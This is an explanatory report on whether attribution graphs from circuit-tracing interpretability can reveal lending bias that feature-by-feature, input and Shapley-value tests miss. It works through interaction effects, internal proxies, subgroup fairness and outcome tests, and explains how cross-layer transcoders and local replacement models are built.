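# Attribution graphs and the risks that feature-by-feature bias testing misses

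## What do feature-level bias tests check, and what is an attribution graph?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the parts of a neural network affected one another to produce a single output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, set out the method used for language models. Other groups soon rebuilt it for openly available models, and by the time Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath surveyed the field, users of the public website Neuronpedia had made more than 7,000 graphs.

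Bias testing is older than attribution graphs and uses mostly different tools. It tests whether a model treats people worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Many bias tests are feature-level tests, which examine one piece of information at a time. They check whether the model may use it, whether the model gives it a reasonable amount of weight, and whether it tracks race or sex. An attribution graph might reveal harm that these tests miss because no single piece of information produces it. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods directly on a large language model, so the case for graphs rests on separate lines of evidence.

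### Testing a lender's model

*The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) uses a hypothetical mortgage lender to study discrimination law. Gillis took mortgage application records from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, added simulated defaults, and trained a machine-learning algorithm to predict how likely each borrower was to default. The lender uses the predicted risk to set the price of the loan. The model's input variables are facts about the loan and the borrower, such as income.

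Under fair lending law, reviewers have traditionally checked a model's list of inputs. They remove race and sex, then look for proxies, variables that carry information about a protected trait without naming it, as a postcode can for race. A stricter reviewer permits only variables on an approved list. If the model is a simple scoring formula, the reviewer can also read each variable's weight (how far the score moves when the variable changes) and judge whether its size makes sense. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule that depended largely on whether a lender could justify the inputs to its algorithm, but it dropped the sections on algorithms from the final rule a year later. In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose a statistical test for inputs, intended to stop a model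 from systematically penalising qualified members of protected groups.

Complicated models have no single weight per variable, so analysts often draw a partial dependence plot instead. Huang and Hooker explain that to draw one for age, the analyst sets every customer's age to the same value, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for each age. They also found that someone can flatten the plotted line, which makes the model look neutral, while leaving prices for real customers almost unchanged.

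An outcome test runs the model on real applications, without examining its inputs, and compares groups by approval rates, prices, or how often the lender wrongly turns away a good borrower. Complaints about the Apple Card in 2019 also concerned outcomes. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, recount that women appeared to receive lower credit limits than similar men, although gender was not an explicit input. A review of the input list would not have revealed this apparent disparity.

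Gillis wants regulators to rely much more on outcome tests. These tests would compare borrowers in similar positions, because a raw gap between groups may partly reflect differences in income or debt. *Discriminating Credit Algorithms* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2020) argues for this change but concedes that discrimination law has always resisted judging a policy on its effects alone. Outcome tests also measure the size of a gap without locating its source in the model.

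### Attribution scores and Shapley values

Analysts compute attribution scores to explain a single decision. Each score measures how far one input variable moved the output up or down from a baseline. The best-known kind is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings fairly among the players. The SHAP method applies it to models.

Suppose the lender's model uses only income and debt, its average predicted risk of default is 10%, and its prediction for one applicant is 16%. With this applicant's income and average debt, the prediction is 13%. With the applicant's debt and average income, it is 11%. Income therefore adds 3 points if it is entered first and 5 points if it is entered after debt. Its Shapley value is the average over the two possible orders, 4 points. Debt's is 2 points by the same method, and the two values add up to the whole 6-point rise.

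On their own, the variables add 3 points and 1 point, but together they add 6. The extra 2 points come from an interaction, because the effect of debt depends on income. The Shapley method splits those 2 points evenly, so the final scores of 4 and 2 don't show the interaction. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (Moradi, 2025) argues that SHAP and similar tools often miss sets of variables that act together, and proposes linking variables in a graph to find such sets. Some extensions of SHAP report interactions separately, but ordinary SHAP gives one number per variable.

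Many tools rank variables for the model as a whole by averaging the absolute scores from all the training cases. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues point out in *Summarize with Caution* (2022) that nobody designed the scores for this use. Cickovic and Serafino add that attribution tools depend on strict assumptions about the data, which rarely hold.

### The parts of a language model

Now suppose the lender gives the whole application, as text, to a large language model. There is no longer a short table of variables to inspect.

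The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a long list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta). At each token position, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds to it.

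A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, each of which computes how strongly the current position should draw on itself and each earlier position, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's stream. The MLP processes each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, simple units that each respond to some pattern in the stream and add a fixed vector to it, scaled by the strength of the response.

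Neither part overwrites anything, so the residual stream at position $j$ is a sum, $X_j = \sum_k c_{kj}$, in which each $c_{kj}$ is the output of one attention head, one MLP or the original embedding. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) note in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that research on the insides of these models generally relies on this property, because it lets a researcher examine one term of the sum alone. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next. The lender might compare the logits for "approve" and "decline".

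Token attribution applies input tests to this setting by scoring each token in the prompt for its effect on the answer. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes list bias detection as one use of this method. A high score on an applicant's first name would be a warning of possible bias, but it would not show how the model used the name.

### Why neurons are hard to read

Testing neurons one by one is hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. A few have a clear meaning, such as a neuron OpenAI found that tracked the sentiment of a text, which Tatsat and Shater (2025) cite in *Beyond the Black Box*, their study of language models in finance. Ameisen and colleagues give superposition as one likely reason for polysemantic neurons. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. A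 neuron that responds to mentions of pregnancy might also respond to Portuguese and to tax law, so a tester who switched it off would have little idea what they had removed.

Researchers therefore train a second network to break the model's activity into cleaner units. The standard design is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an internal state $x$ and computes a much longer list of activities,

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b),$$

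where ReLU sets every negative value to zero. It then rebuilds the state as $x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,h$. Training minimises

$$\|x - x'\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|h\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises activity in the list, which drives most entries to zero; $\alpha$ sets the balance. Each entry of $h$ is a feature. Only a small fraction of the features are active at any one position, and many of them correspond to something a person can name. Tatsat and Shater describe a question about the capital of France that activates features for the French flag, the Eiffel Tower and wine. Another AI model usually proposes the names, based on the texts on which each feature is most active. These labels are informed guesses, so a feature called "women applicants" may respond to something narrower or broader.

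Attribution graphs mostly use a close relative of this network, the transcoder, which imitates what an MLP does instead of rebuilding a state. It is still an open question whether the extra network is needed. MLP neurons are harder to read, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that they give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

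A tester can use features to do inside the model what the reviewer did to the lender's input list. The tester finds a feature whose label mentions sex or ethnicity, measures its activity on an application, turns the feature down, and checks whether the decision changes. Other researchers score whole attention heads. The DiffHeads method, which *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) audits, starts from forced choices such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. It sorts the model's answers into fair and unfair sets, scores every head on each set, and disables the heads that score high only on the unfair one. Both methods examine more than the list of inputs, but they still score one unit at a time.

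### What the graph adds

An attribution graph records units and the connections between them. Its nodes are the tokens of one prompt, the features active on that prompt, the likely output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to capture. Each arrow has a number for how much one node directly contributed to the next. For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph, reduced to three nodes, is Dallas → Texas → Austin. Token attribution would show that "Dallas" mattered but would miss Texas, because that word isn't in the prompt. A list of active features would include Texas without showing whether it contributed to the answer. The graph shows Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin, and a researcher can test that by suppressing the Texas feature in the real model and checking whether "Austin" becomes less likely.

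Real graphs are far less tidy, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows even after Ameisen and colleagues discard the weak connections. Someone then has to group the features that play the same role into "supernodes". Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave that task to a language model, which recovered the intermediate step (Texas, in the Dallas case) on 97 of 100 prompts of this type.

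Each graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers. For the lender, a graph covers one applicant's refusal, so examining a pattern of refusals takes many graphs.

### Two terms with several meanings

The term "attribution graph" had other meanings before 2025 and still does. In *Summit* (2019), a tool for visualising image classifiers, the nodes are channels, which are internal maps of where some visual pattern occurs in a picture, and one graph summarises a whole class of images. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2025), in *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, also use channels, but in an image generator, and they use the graph to find and repair bias. Their paper is not evidence about language models.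 The 41% cut in disparity between groups that they report came from a training procedure that used the graph as one of several parts.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, start from transcoder features but add up the scores by token position, so each node stands for the state of one token at one layer. Ferrando and Voita's *Information Flow Routes* (2024) builds a similar graph under a different name. No node in such a graph can be labelled with a concept such as "Texas". Other graphs, like the one Chen and colleagues build, use whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) applies this kind of graph to GPT-2 and Llama 2, ranking the connections by their importance for biased output and removing up to ten of the highest-ranked. Ameisen and colleagues prefer smaller units because a large component plays many unrelated roles,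 which makes it harder to say what a bias consists of.

The word "feature" is even more ambiguous. In statistics and credit scoring, a feature is an input variable, and "feature attribution" means SHAP and similar methods. In research on the insides of models, a feature is an internal unit. Ameisen and colleagues took the word from the "feature detectors" of neuroscience, while some of their colleagues say "latent". Tatsat and Shater use both senses within a few pages. If a bank reports "no biased features", it could mean the inputs on its application form or the units inside its model, and either could be biased even if the other is not.

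### The claim for graphs

The claim is that an attribution graph can reveal interactions and feedback loops even when each feature's weight looks acceptable by itself. For example, suppose the lender's model has a feature for career breaks that counts slightly against most applicants but heavily against those for whom a motherhood feature is also active. If the motherhood feature has no effect by itself, a tester who examined the two features separately could pass both.

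In a feedback loop, an effect strengthens its own cause. For example, the model might write a doubtful remark early in its assessment of an applicant, and that remark, now part of the text, might push the next sentence further towards refusal. Or the lender might train its next model on records shaped by past refusals. These loops unfold over many outputs. An attribution graph covers only one output, and all its arrows run from earlier steps of the computation to later ones, so the feedback half of the claim is harder to support.

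## How can a model be biased when every feature weight looks acceptable?

Two inputs are enough to produce a harm that tests of single inputs miss.

### A two-input example

Suppose the lender's model scores applicants on two yes-or-no facts, A and B. Each is true of half the applicants, and knowing one gives no information about the other, as with two fair coin flips. The disadvantaged group is everyone for whom exactly one of the two is true. The score is

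$$s = 0.1A + 0.1B - 0.6\,[A \neq B],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. Each of the four types of applicant makes up a quarter of the total. The last two columns of the table give Shapley values, measured from the average score of −0.2.

| A | B | In the group? | Score | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
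| 1 | 0 | Yes | −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | −0.5 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.2 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

Everyone in the group scores −0.5, while everyone else averages 0.1. If the lender approves scores of 0 or more, it rejects the whole group and approves all the other applicants.

A reviewer looking for proxies would find that A doesn't correlate with the group, because half of the applicants with A belong to the group and so do half of those without it. The reviewer might then check A's main effect, which is the average change in the score when A goes from 0 to 1. The average score is −0.25 without A and −0.15 with it, so the main effect is 0.1. A partial dependence plot would show the same small rise, and a linear regression of the score on A and B would give each a weight of 0.1. B gives the same results, so both inputs pass.

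This is a worst case, because the balance depends on the coins being fair. If A and B were each true of 60% of applicants, 40% of those with A would belong to the group, compared with 60% of those without it, and a correlation test would detect the difference. Real data would rarely balance so exactly, so a single-input test is more likely to find a weak signal than none, but a reviewer might well dismiss it.

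### Tests that flag the harm

An outcome test finds the problem immediately by comparing −0.5 with 0.1, provided that the tester knows who belongs to the group.

In another test, the tester shuffles one input, reassigning the values of A at random among the applicants, then reruns the model and remeasures the gap. The shuffled A has no connection with the applicant's real group, so the penalty now falls equally often on both groups. Both averages become −0.2 and the gap disappears. Shuffling B instead also removes the whole gap. The test therefore flags both inputs, but neither result shows that the harm comes from the pair. Adding the two reductions gives a hint, because they come to 1.2, twice the gap. If A and B contributed separately, the reductions would add up to 0.6.

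Averaging the Shapley values by group also flags both inputs, since A and B each average −0.15 inside the group and +0.15 outside it. But a very different model could produce the same four averages. Suppose a score simply added 0.6 for A and 0.6 for B, and each fact were true of 25% of the group and 75% of everyone else. A and B would then be ordinary proxies, and neutralising one would remove half of the gap. In the original example it would remove all of it, and the tester can't tell from the averages which situation applies.

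*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) addresses this weakness of single-input scores by applying the attribution method twice, which gives each pair of inputs a score. In a test on artificial data from a formula with known interactions, the pair scores matched the formula.

In the two-input example, a similar calculation with Shapley values shows that the joint term accounts for the entire gap. The term is −0.3 for everyone in the group and +0.3 for everyone else. With so few inputs, a tester can identify a joint effect without a graph of the model's internals. This gets harder with more inputs, because a model with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples.

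### Proxies that the model computes for itself

The bracket in the score, [A ≠ B], is a perfect proxy for group membership because it equals 1 for exactly the people in the group. The model computes this proxy from A and B, although no input is a proxy by itself.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, gave this a formal definition. They split a program into an intermediate computation and the rest of the program, which uses its result. The program makes "proxy use" of a protected trait if the intermediate result has a strong association with the trait and also influences the output. For an intermediate result $X$ and a trait $Z$, they measure association by

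$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X\mid Z) + H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the probability that the decision changes when the program receives the intermediate result of another, randomly chosen person. In the two-input example, A has an association of 0 with the group. The bracket has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5, because a random swap changes its value half of the time and every such change flips the decision.

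The association has to hold in both directions. Enough inputs taken together can predict almost any trait, so nearly every model would count as biased under a one-way rule.

Datta and colleagues tried their method on census data covering about 48,000 people. To predict high income without using marital status, they removed that variable and trained a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree relied on relationship status, which was nearly the same thing, so they removed that too and retrained. The new tree's predictions had little association with marital status, but one part of the tree combined age, sex and capital losses into a new proxy for it. The proxy's association and influence were both 0.1, making it far weaker than the bracket in the example. Still, it shows that a training algorithm can build a substitute after a reviewer deletes the obvious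 variable.

An outcome test can also miss an internal proxy. The companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), describes a hypothetical bank that wants to hide its use of race. In mostly white postcodes, it accepts applicants who are keen on a loan and refuses those who are not. In mostly black postcodes, it does the reverse, so its offers go to people who will probably turn them down. If half of each population is keen, the approval rates are equal, even though the bank sorted applicants by race to make its decisions. A tester could catch this by comparing the loans that people took out, but only if they thought to measure that.

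A milder version appears in a real case, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which concerned promotion exams for 118 firefighters in New Haven. The decision rule as a whole had an association of 0.044 with race, while its branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. The differences are small and so is the sample, but they show how an overall figure can understate the association within each branch.

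Datta and colleagues also proved that a tester cannot define proxy use satisfactorily from a program's inputs and outputs alone. They set four requirements:

- Direct use of the trait counts as proxy use.
- Replacing the trait with a perfect predictor of it doesn't change the verdict.
- Adding an input that the program ignores doesn't change the verdict either.
- A program whose inputs are independent of the trait is innocent.

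No definition based only on inputs and outputs can meet all four, because a proxy's effect can cancel out before it reaches the output. For example, a program might receive an applicant's sex and the result of a coin flip, which someone has reversed for women. The program uses the applicant's sex to undo the reversal and outputs the original flip, so its output is identical to that of a program that reads the original flip directly and never uses sex.

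Their definition therefore depends on the steps of the program. This is a good theoretical reason to look inside a model, but, awkwardly, two programs that treat every person identically can receive different verdicts. Someone who cares only about results would say that the coin-flip program harms nobody, while someone who thinks a lender should never use an applicant's sex would still object to it.

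The method is also limited to models with readable steps, such as decision trees and linear models. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) adapted the definition to linear regression. A language model has no readable list of steps. The features in an attribution graph might serve as the intermediate computations, but none of these papers tested that idea. Datta and colleagues also acknowledge that their search examines one expression at a time, so it can miss a group of weak proxies that are influential together.

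### Subgroups that nobody compared

An outcome test works on the two-input example because the tester already knows which group to examine. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows what can happen when the tester doesn't know, using a hypothetical model that approves black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, the model approves half of each race and half of each sex. Testing by race and then by sex therefore finds equal approval rates, although the model rejects every black woman and every white man. This model has the same structure as the two-input example, with protected traits as the inputs.

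Testing combinations of traits as well can require a very large number of tests, because $d$ yes-or-no traits have about $2^d$ combinations, so 20 traits give more than a million. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching a rich family of subgroups for the worst violation is computationally hard in the worst case, so no fast method is guaranteed to find it. But their proof also shows that the search is equivalent to a standard learning problem, for which practitioners have methods that usually work well.

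They used this result to set up a game between two algorithms, in which a "learner" proposes a model, an "auditor" looks for the subgroup that the model treats most unequally, and the learner adjusts the model. They ran it on data from 1,994 US communities, with a model that predicted which had high rates of violent crime. The auditor could define a subgroup by any weighted combination of 18 attributes, most of them about race. The learner found models that roughly equalised false alarms across all those subgroups and were still accurate enough to be useful.

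Kearns and colleagues found that standard training methods produced similar violations on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments by some of the same researchers, in which several common methods for making models fairer often equalised results for each trait separately but left substantial gaps for combinations of traits.

Any imperfect model would fail a test of every conceivable subgroup, because a tester can always group together the people the model misjudges after seeing the results. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of subgroup matter, and the test will not measure unfairness to the rest.

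### Importance scores that vary between groups

In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) looked for subgroups by comparing how much each input variable mattered, rather than by comparing outcomes. They credit the intuition to an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which bright students in the majority tend to study finance, while bright students in a minority have been steered towards mathematics. A model that selects finance students will find most of the bright students but overlook those in the minority, because studying finance is a useful sign of ability only in the majority.

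Their measure, the feature importance disparity, is the difference between a variable's importance in a subgroup and its importance in the whole dataset. In the two-input example, A's average Shapley value is −0.15 in the group and 0 overall, so the disparity is 0.15. Their algorithm searches for the variable and subgroup with the largest disparity, including subgroups that combine several sensitive traits.

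Feature importance differed greatly between some subgroups and the whole dataset in all 16 combinations of datasets and importance measures tested. In one dataset of school students, absences had an average Shapley value of −0.15 overall but −2.1 in a subgroup of about 2% of students, defined mainly by whether the parents lived together and where the home was. Subgroups that combined traits gave larger disparities than single-trait subgroups in about half of the cases, and disparities about as large in the rest.

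A large disparity in a feature's importance does not always mean harm. In COMPAS, a much-studied dataset on reoffending, the number of previous offences mattered far more for a subgroup of mostly Native American and African American men, about 9% of the data. The model's accuracy was only about 1% lower for them, and its false positive rate about 1% higher. The finding was still useful, because training a separate model for the subgroup raised accuracy by 7% and cut false positives by 7.5%. Across the experiments, subgroups with large disparities often had different error rates or approval rates, but not always worse ones. Chang and colleagues present the method as a guide to where an analyst should look.

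In *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026) directly measure how much an input contributes to bias. They shuffle or remove a variable, retrain the model, and record how much the bias changes. In the census income data, the category "husband" contributed most to bias by sex, while weekly working hours improved accuracy but also increased bias. In German credit records, the length and size of the loan improved prediction without adding much bias.

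This kind of score would flag both inputs in the two-input example, since removing either one removes the gap. It wouldn't show that they work together, and Little and colleagues leave interactions to future work. Their simulated data had two variables that correlated with the protected trait, and the scores correctly picked out both, but the data contained no joint effect.

The faster version of Little and colleagues' method may be worse at finding bias that arises only when variables are combined. To avoid retraining for every variable, it trains thousands of small models, each on a random fifth of the variables and a fifth of the people. It scores each variable by comparing the average bias of all the models with that of the models trained without it. A variable that causes bias alone appears in about 20% of the models. Two particular variables appear together in only about 4%, so if a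 bias of the same size required both, the score would be about a fifth as large. Little and colleagues didn't test this case, but the estimate follows from their settings.

### Fair parts and unfair systems

In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved a related result for whole models that work together, rather than for input variables or steps inside one model. They use a definition called individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of a good outcome. They ask whether a system made from individually fair models is also fair.

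In Dwork and Ilvento's main example, a job advertiser and a household goods advertiser compete for one space on a web page. The job advertiser bids for each of two equally qualified people with a probability of 80%. The household goods advertiser bids for one of them, a new parent, 50% of the time and for the other 10% of the time, and it wins whenever both advertisers bid. The new parent therefore sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, and the other person with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, even though each advertiser followed a rule that was fair for its own purpose. Dwork and Ilvento proved that fair models can combine to produce unfair results like this whatever rule the platform uses to settle ties, as long as the two tasks distinguish between people at all.

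Trying to correct the imbalance can hide it. If the job advertiser notices that too few women see its advertisement, it may bid more to reach all women. It then reaches more women without children but still loses mothers to the household advertiser. Equal numbers of men and women can then see the advertisement even though mothers rarely do. The advertiser may have no data on who is a parent, and in some places the law may forbid collecting it, so it can't run the subgroup test that would reveal the problem.

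Repeated decisions can also create a gap between groups. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75% chance of admission at any college, while in another group half have a 50% chance and half are certain to get in. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies to two colleges, 93.75% of the first group get at least one offer, compared with 87.5% of the second.

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot reliably show whether a system is fair. They also show that apparently unfair components can combine into a fair system, so such tests can raise false alarms as well as miss real harm. In some cases, a simple remedy is for the platform to choose one advertiser at random before looking at the user, then apply only that advertiser's rule.

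The components in the theorems are complete decision-makers that each select people, but a feature inside a language model doesn't select anybody, and no one has defined what it would mean for a feature to be individually fair. The theorems therefore support doubts about feature-by-feature testing only by analogy. The two-input example and the work on proxy use apply more directly.

### The legal case against reviewing inputs

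Gillis makes a similar argument about fair lending law. She calls relying on input checks "the input fallacy", because it encourages people to believe that a lender can prevent discrimination by excluding the right variables.

Gillis distinguishes two ways an input can carry bias. It may accurately record an existing disadvantage, as a woman's income does if employers have underpaid her, or it may measure the borrower badly. Removing race and sex from the inputs solves neither problem. It also doesn't guarantee that the model ignores race, because large datasets contain so many correlations that Gillis thinks nobody can rule out a flexible algorithm reconstructing race from the other inputs. The census tree that reconstructed marital status from age, sex and capital losses is a small example.

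Stricter input rules that limit a model to a short list of approved variables make its predictions less accurate. They may also shut out people whom traditional credit data serve badly, since newer kinds of data might have shown that they could repay. Gillis warns that fair lending law could therefore end up protecting existing inequality.

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a protected trait, and disparate impact is an unjustified difference in results from an apparently neutral policy. Courts have always considered outcomes in disparate impact cases. Gillis argues that they must also consider outcomes in disparate treatment cases involving algorithms, because they can no longer tell from the list of inputs whether a lender has taken race into account.

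Bartlett and colleagues defend their input test partly on legal grounds, arguing that judging a model only by its predictive accuracy conflicts with long-standing US law against discrimination. That is a fair objection to accuracy as a standard, but input tests still miss the problem in the two-input example, because any test that checks A and B separately for a link with the group would pass both. Gillis's evidence against input tests is also limited. She simulated the defaults in her data, so her results show that input review can fail, but not how often it fails at actual lenders.

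### How far outcome tests can go

These are arguments against testing parts in isolation. They don't show that a tester needs an attribution graph, since in most of the examples a well-chosen comparison of outcomes reveals the harm.

In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Nyarko and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 personal loans from a large US online lending platform. The platform's model did not use race or sex, so a check for those inputs would have found nothing wrong. The researchers instead compared profits across groups. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. An unusually high profit from one group suggests that the lender has overcharged it.

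Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, while loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. The lender's prices therefore favoured men and Black borrowers relative to their risk, and women paid too much. The test required only repayment records and estimates of each borrower's race and sex, which the platform inferred from names and, for race, location.

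Coots and colleagues then looked for the cause, again without a graph. The platform withheld its risk scores, so they trained their own model on the same input variables. Their model underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors, but fair lending law prohibits lenders from doing this.

The result of a bias test depends on which outcome it compares. Raw gaps in approval rates can reflect differences in creditworthiness, and default rates can mislead too. Suppose a lender judges every applicant's risk perfectly and approves everyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If one group has more approved borrowers at 9% and another has more at 2%, their default rates will differ even though the lender applied the same standard to both. Comparing profits avoids this problem only if the lender doesn't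 demand extra profit for riskier loans. The lender that Coots and colleagues studied did demand it, so they checked its target returns. Some of its highest targets were for Black and male borrowers, so caution about risk can't explain why their loans earned less.

For a lender that keeps good records, a test like this is cheaper than tracing a model's internal features, and it measures the harm people experience. An argument for attribution graphs therefore has to start with what such a test misses.

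### What would be left for a graph to add

Attribution graphs might add to outcome tests by showing where in a model the bias arises. Coots and colleagues could show that a model trained on the lender's variables misjudged risk, but not which computations inside the lender's own model were responsible. In the two-input example, an outcome test shows a gap of 0.6 but gives no reason to examine A and B over other inputs. With a graph that showed both inputs feeding a shared penalty, an engineer would know where to intervene.

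How a model produces a bias can matter as much as where the bias is in the model, because some proxies are defensible. Datta and colleagues trained a model to predict which school students would get poor grades and found that it used study time, a proxy for alcohol use. They judged this acceptable because study time is plainly relevant to grades. Similarly, a person who accuses a lender of disparate impact must first identify the policy responsible, and the lender can then defend that policy if it needs it to assess creditworthiness. Two models with the same gap could therefore deserve different verdicts if one produced it by using borrowers' debts and the other by inferring their sex.

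The third possibility is a warning about untested cases. An outcome test covers only the people in the test data. Suppose the lender tries its model on 1,000 applications, of which 2% mention motherhood and 2% mention a career break. If the two were unrelated, the tester would expect fewer than one application to mention both, and a severe penalty for the combination could go unnoticed. A graph of one such application might expose the penalty, and the tester could then write more applications like it and check the decisions. But someone would first have to trace an application with both.

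## How is an attribution graph built?

Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs in two stages. First, they train a transcoder on a large body of text, once for each language model. Then, for each prompt they study, they rewrite the model in terms of the transcoder's features and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.

### Training the transcoder

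Sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to tracing how features affect one another through an MLP. They can describe the state before and after the MLP, but not the computation in between. The MLP's response to one feature depends on everything else in the state, so an earlier feature's contribution to a later one has no fixed value. A transcoder avoids this problem by approximating the MLP itself, using sparse features in place of neurons.

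At layer $\ell$, the transcoder takes the residual stream $x^\ell$ and computes the feature activities

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell).$$

Each row of the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}^\ell$ sets the pattern to which one feature responds. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. In a cross-layer transcoder, the estimate of the MLP's output $y^\ell$ combines features from that layer and all earlier ones:

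$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

The estimate for layer 5 therefore adds up contributions from features at layers 1 to 5, while a per-layer transcoder would use only those at layer 5. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big).$$

As in a sparse autoencoder, the first term penalises errors and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises activity. The tanh function rises quickly and then levels off at 1, so each clearly active feature adds about the same penalty however strong it is. Training therefore favours using few features. The constant $c$ controls how soon the curve levels off. The penalty includes the size of the feature's decoder because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making activities tiny and decoders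 huge.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoders averaged 88 active features per token in the research model and 235 in Haiku. Their reconstruction error, relative to the size of the MLP outputs, was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

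Those errors build up from layer to layer. When the researchers replaced the small model's MLPs with transcoder features alone, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. They chose fairly hard prompts, which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

### Matching the model on one prompt

The substitute gives a different output from the model too often to explain a particular decision, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They call the corrected version the local replacement model.

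Researchers run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position draws on the others. The model also repeatedly rescales its residual stream by dividing it by a measure of the stream's size, and researchers record these divisors, called normalisation denominators. The local replacement model uses both sets of recorded values as constants.

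The researchers then compare the transcoder's output with the real MLP output at every layer and position, and add the difference back as another constant. If one number in the real output is 5.0 and the transcoder produces 4.3, the correction is 0.7. The corrections at each layer and position form an error node in the graph. An error node can contribute to later nodes, but it has no incoming edges, so a researcher cannot trace a decision back past it.

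After these corrections, every internal state and logit in the local replacement model is identical to the original model's on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error nodes supply whatever it misses, so even a useless transcoder would match perfectly. The corrections are valid only for that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a tangent line, which touches a curve at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

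Freezing attention has a cost too. The graph includes the information that attention moved between positions, but leaves out why attention moved it.

### Computing the edges

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only non-linear steps left are the features' own thresholds. Everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by constants. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

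$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s\to t}$ is the fixed weight between the two.

The weight measures how well the vector the source adds to the residual stream matches the pattern the target responds to. Suppose a feature for Dallas adds the vector (2, 1), and a feature for Texas in the next layer has the encoder (0.3, −0.1). The weight is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the Dallas feature has an activity of 4, the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If an attention head carried the vector from another position with an attention weight of 0.25, and otherwise left it unchanged, the edge would be 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

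The incoming edges add up to the target's total input before its threshold. Suppose the Texas feature has three sources:

| Source | Activity | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "State" feature | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Error node | – | – | −0.4 |
| **Total input** | | | **2.2** |

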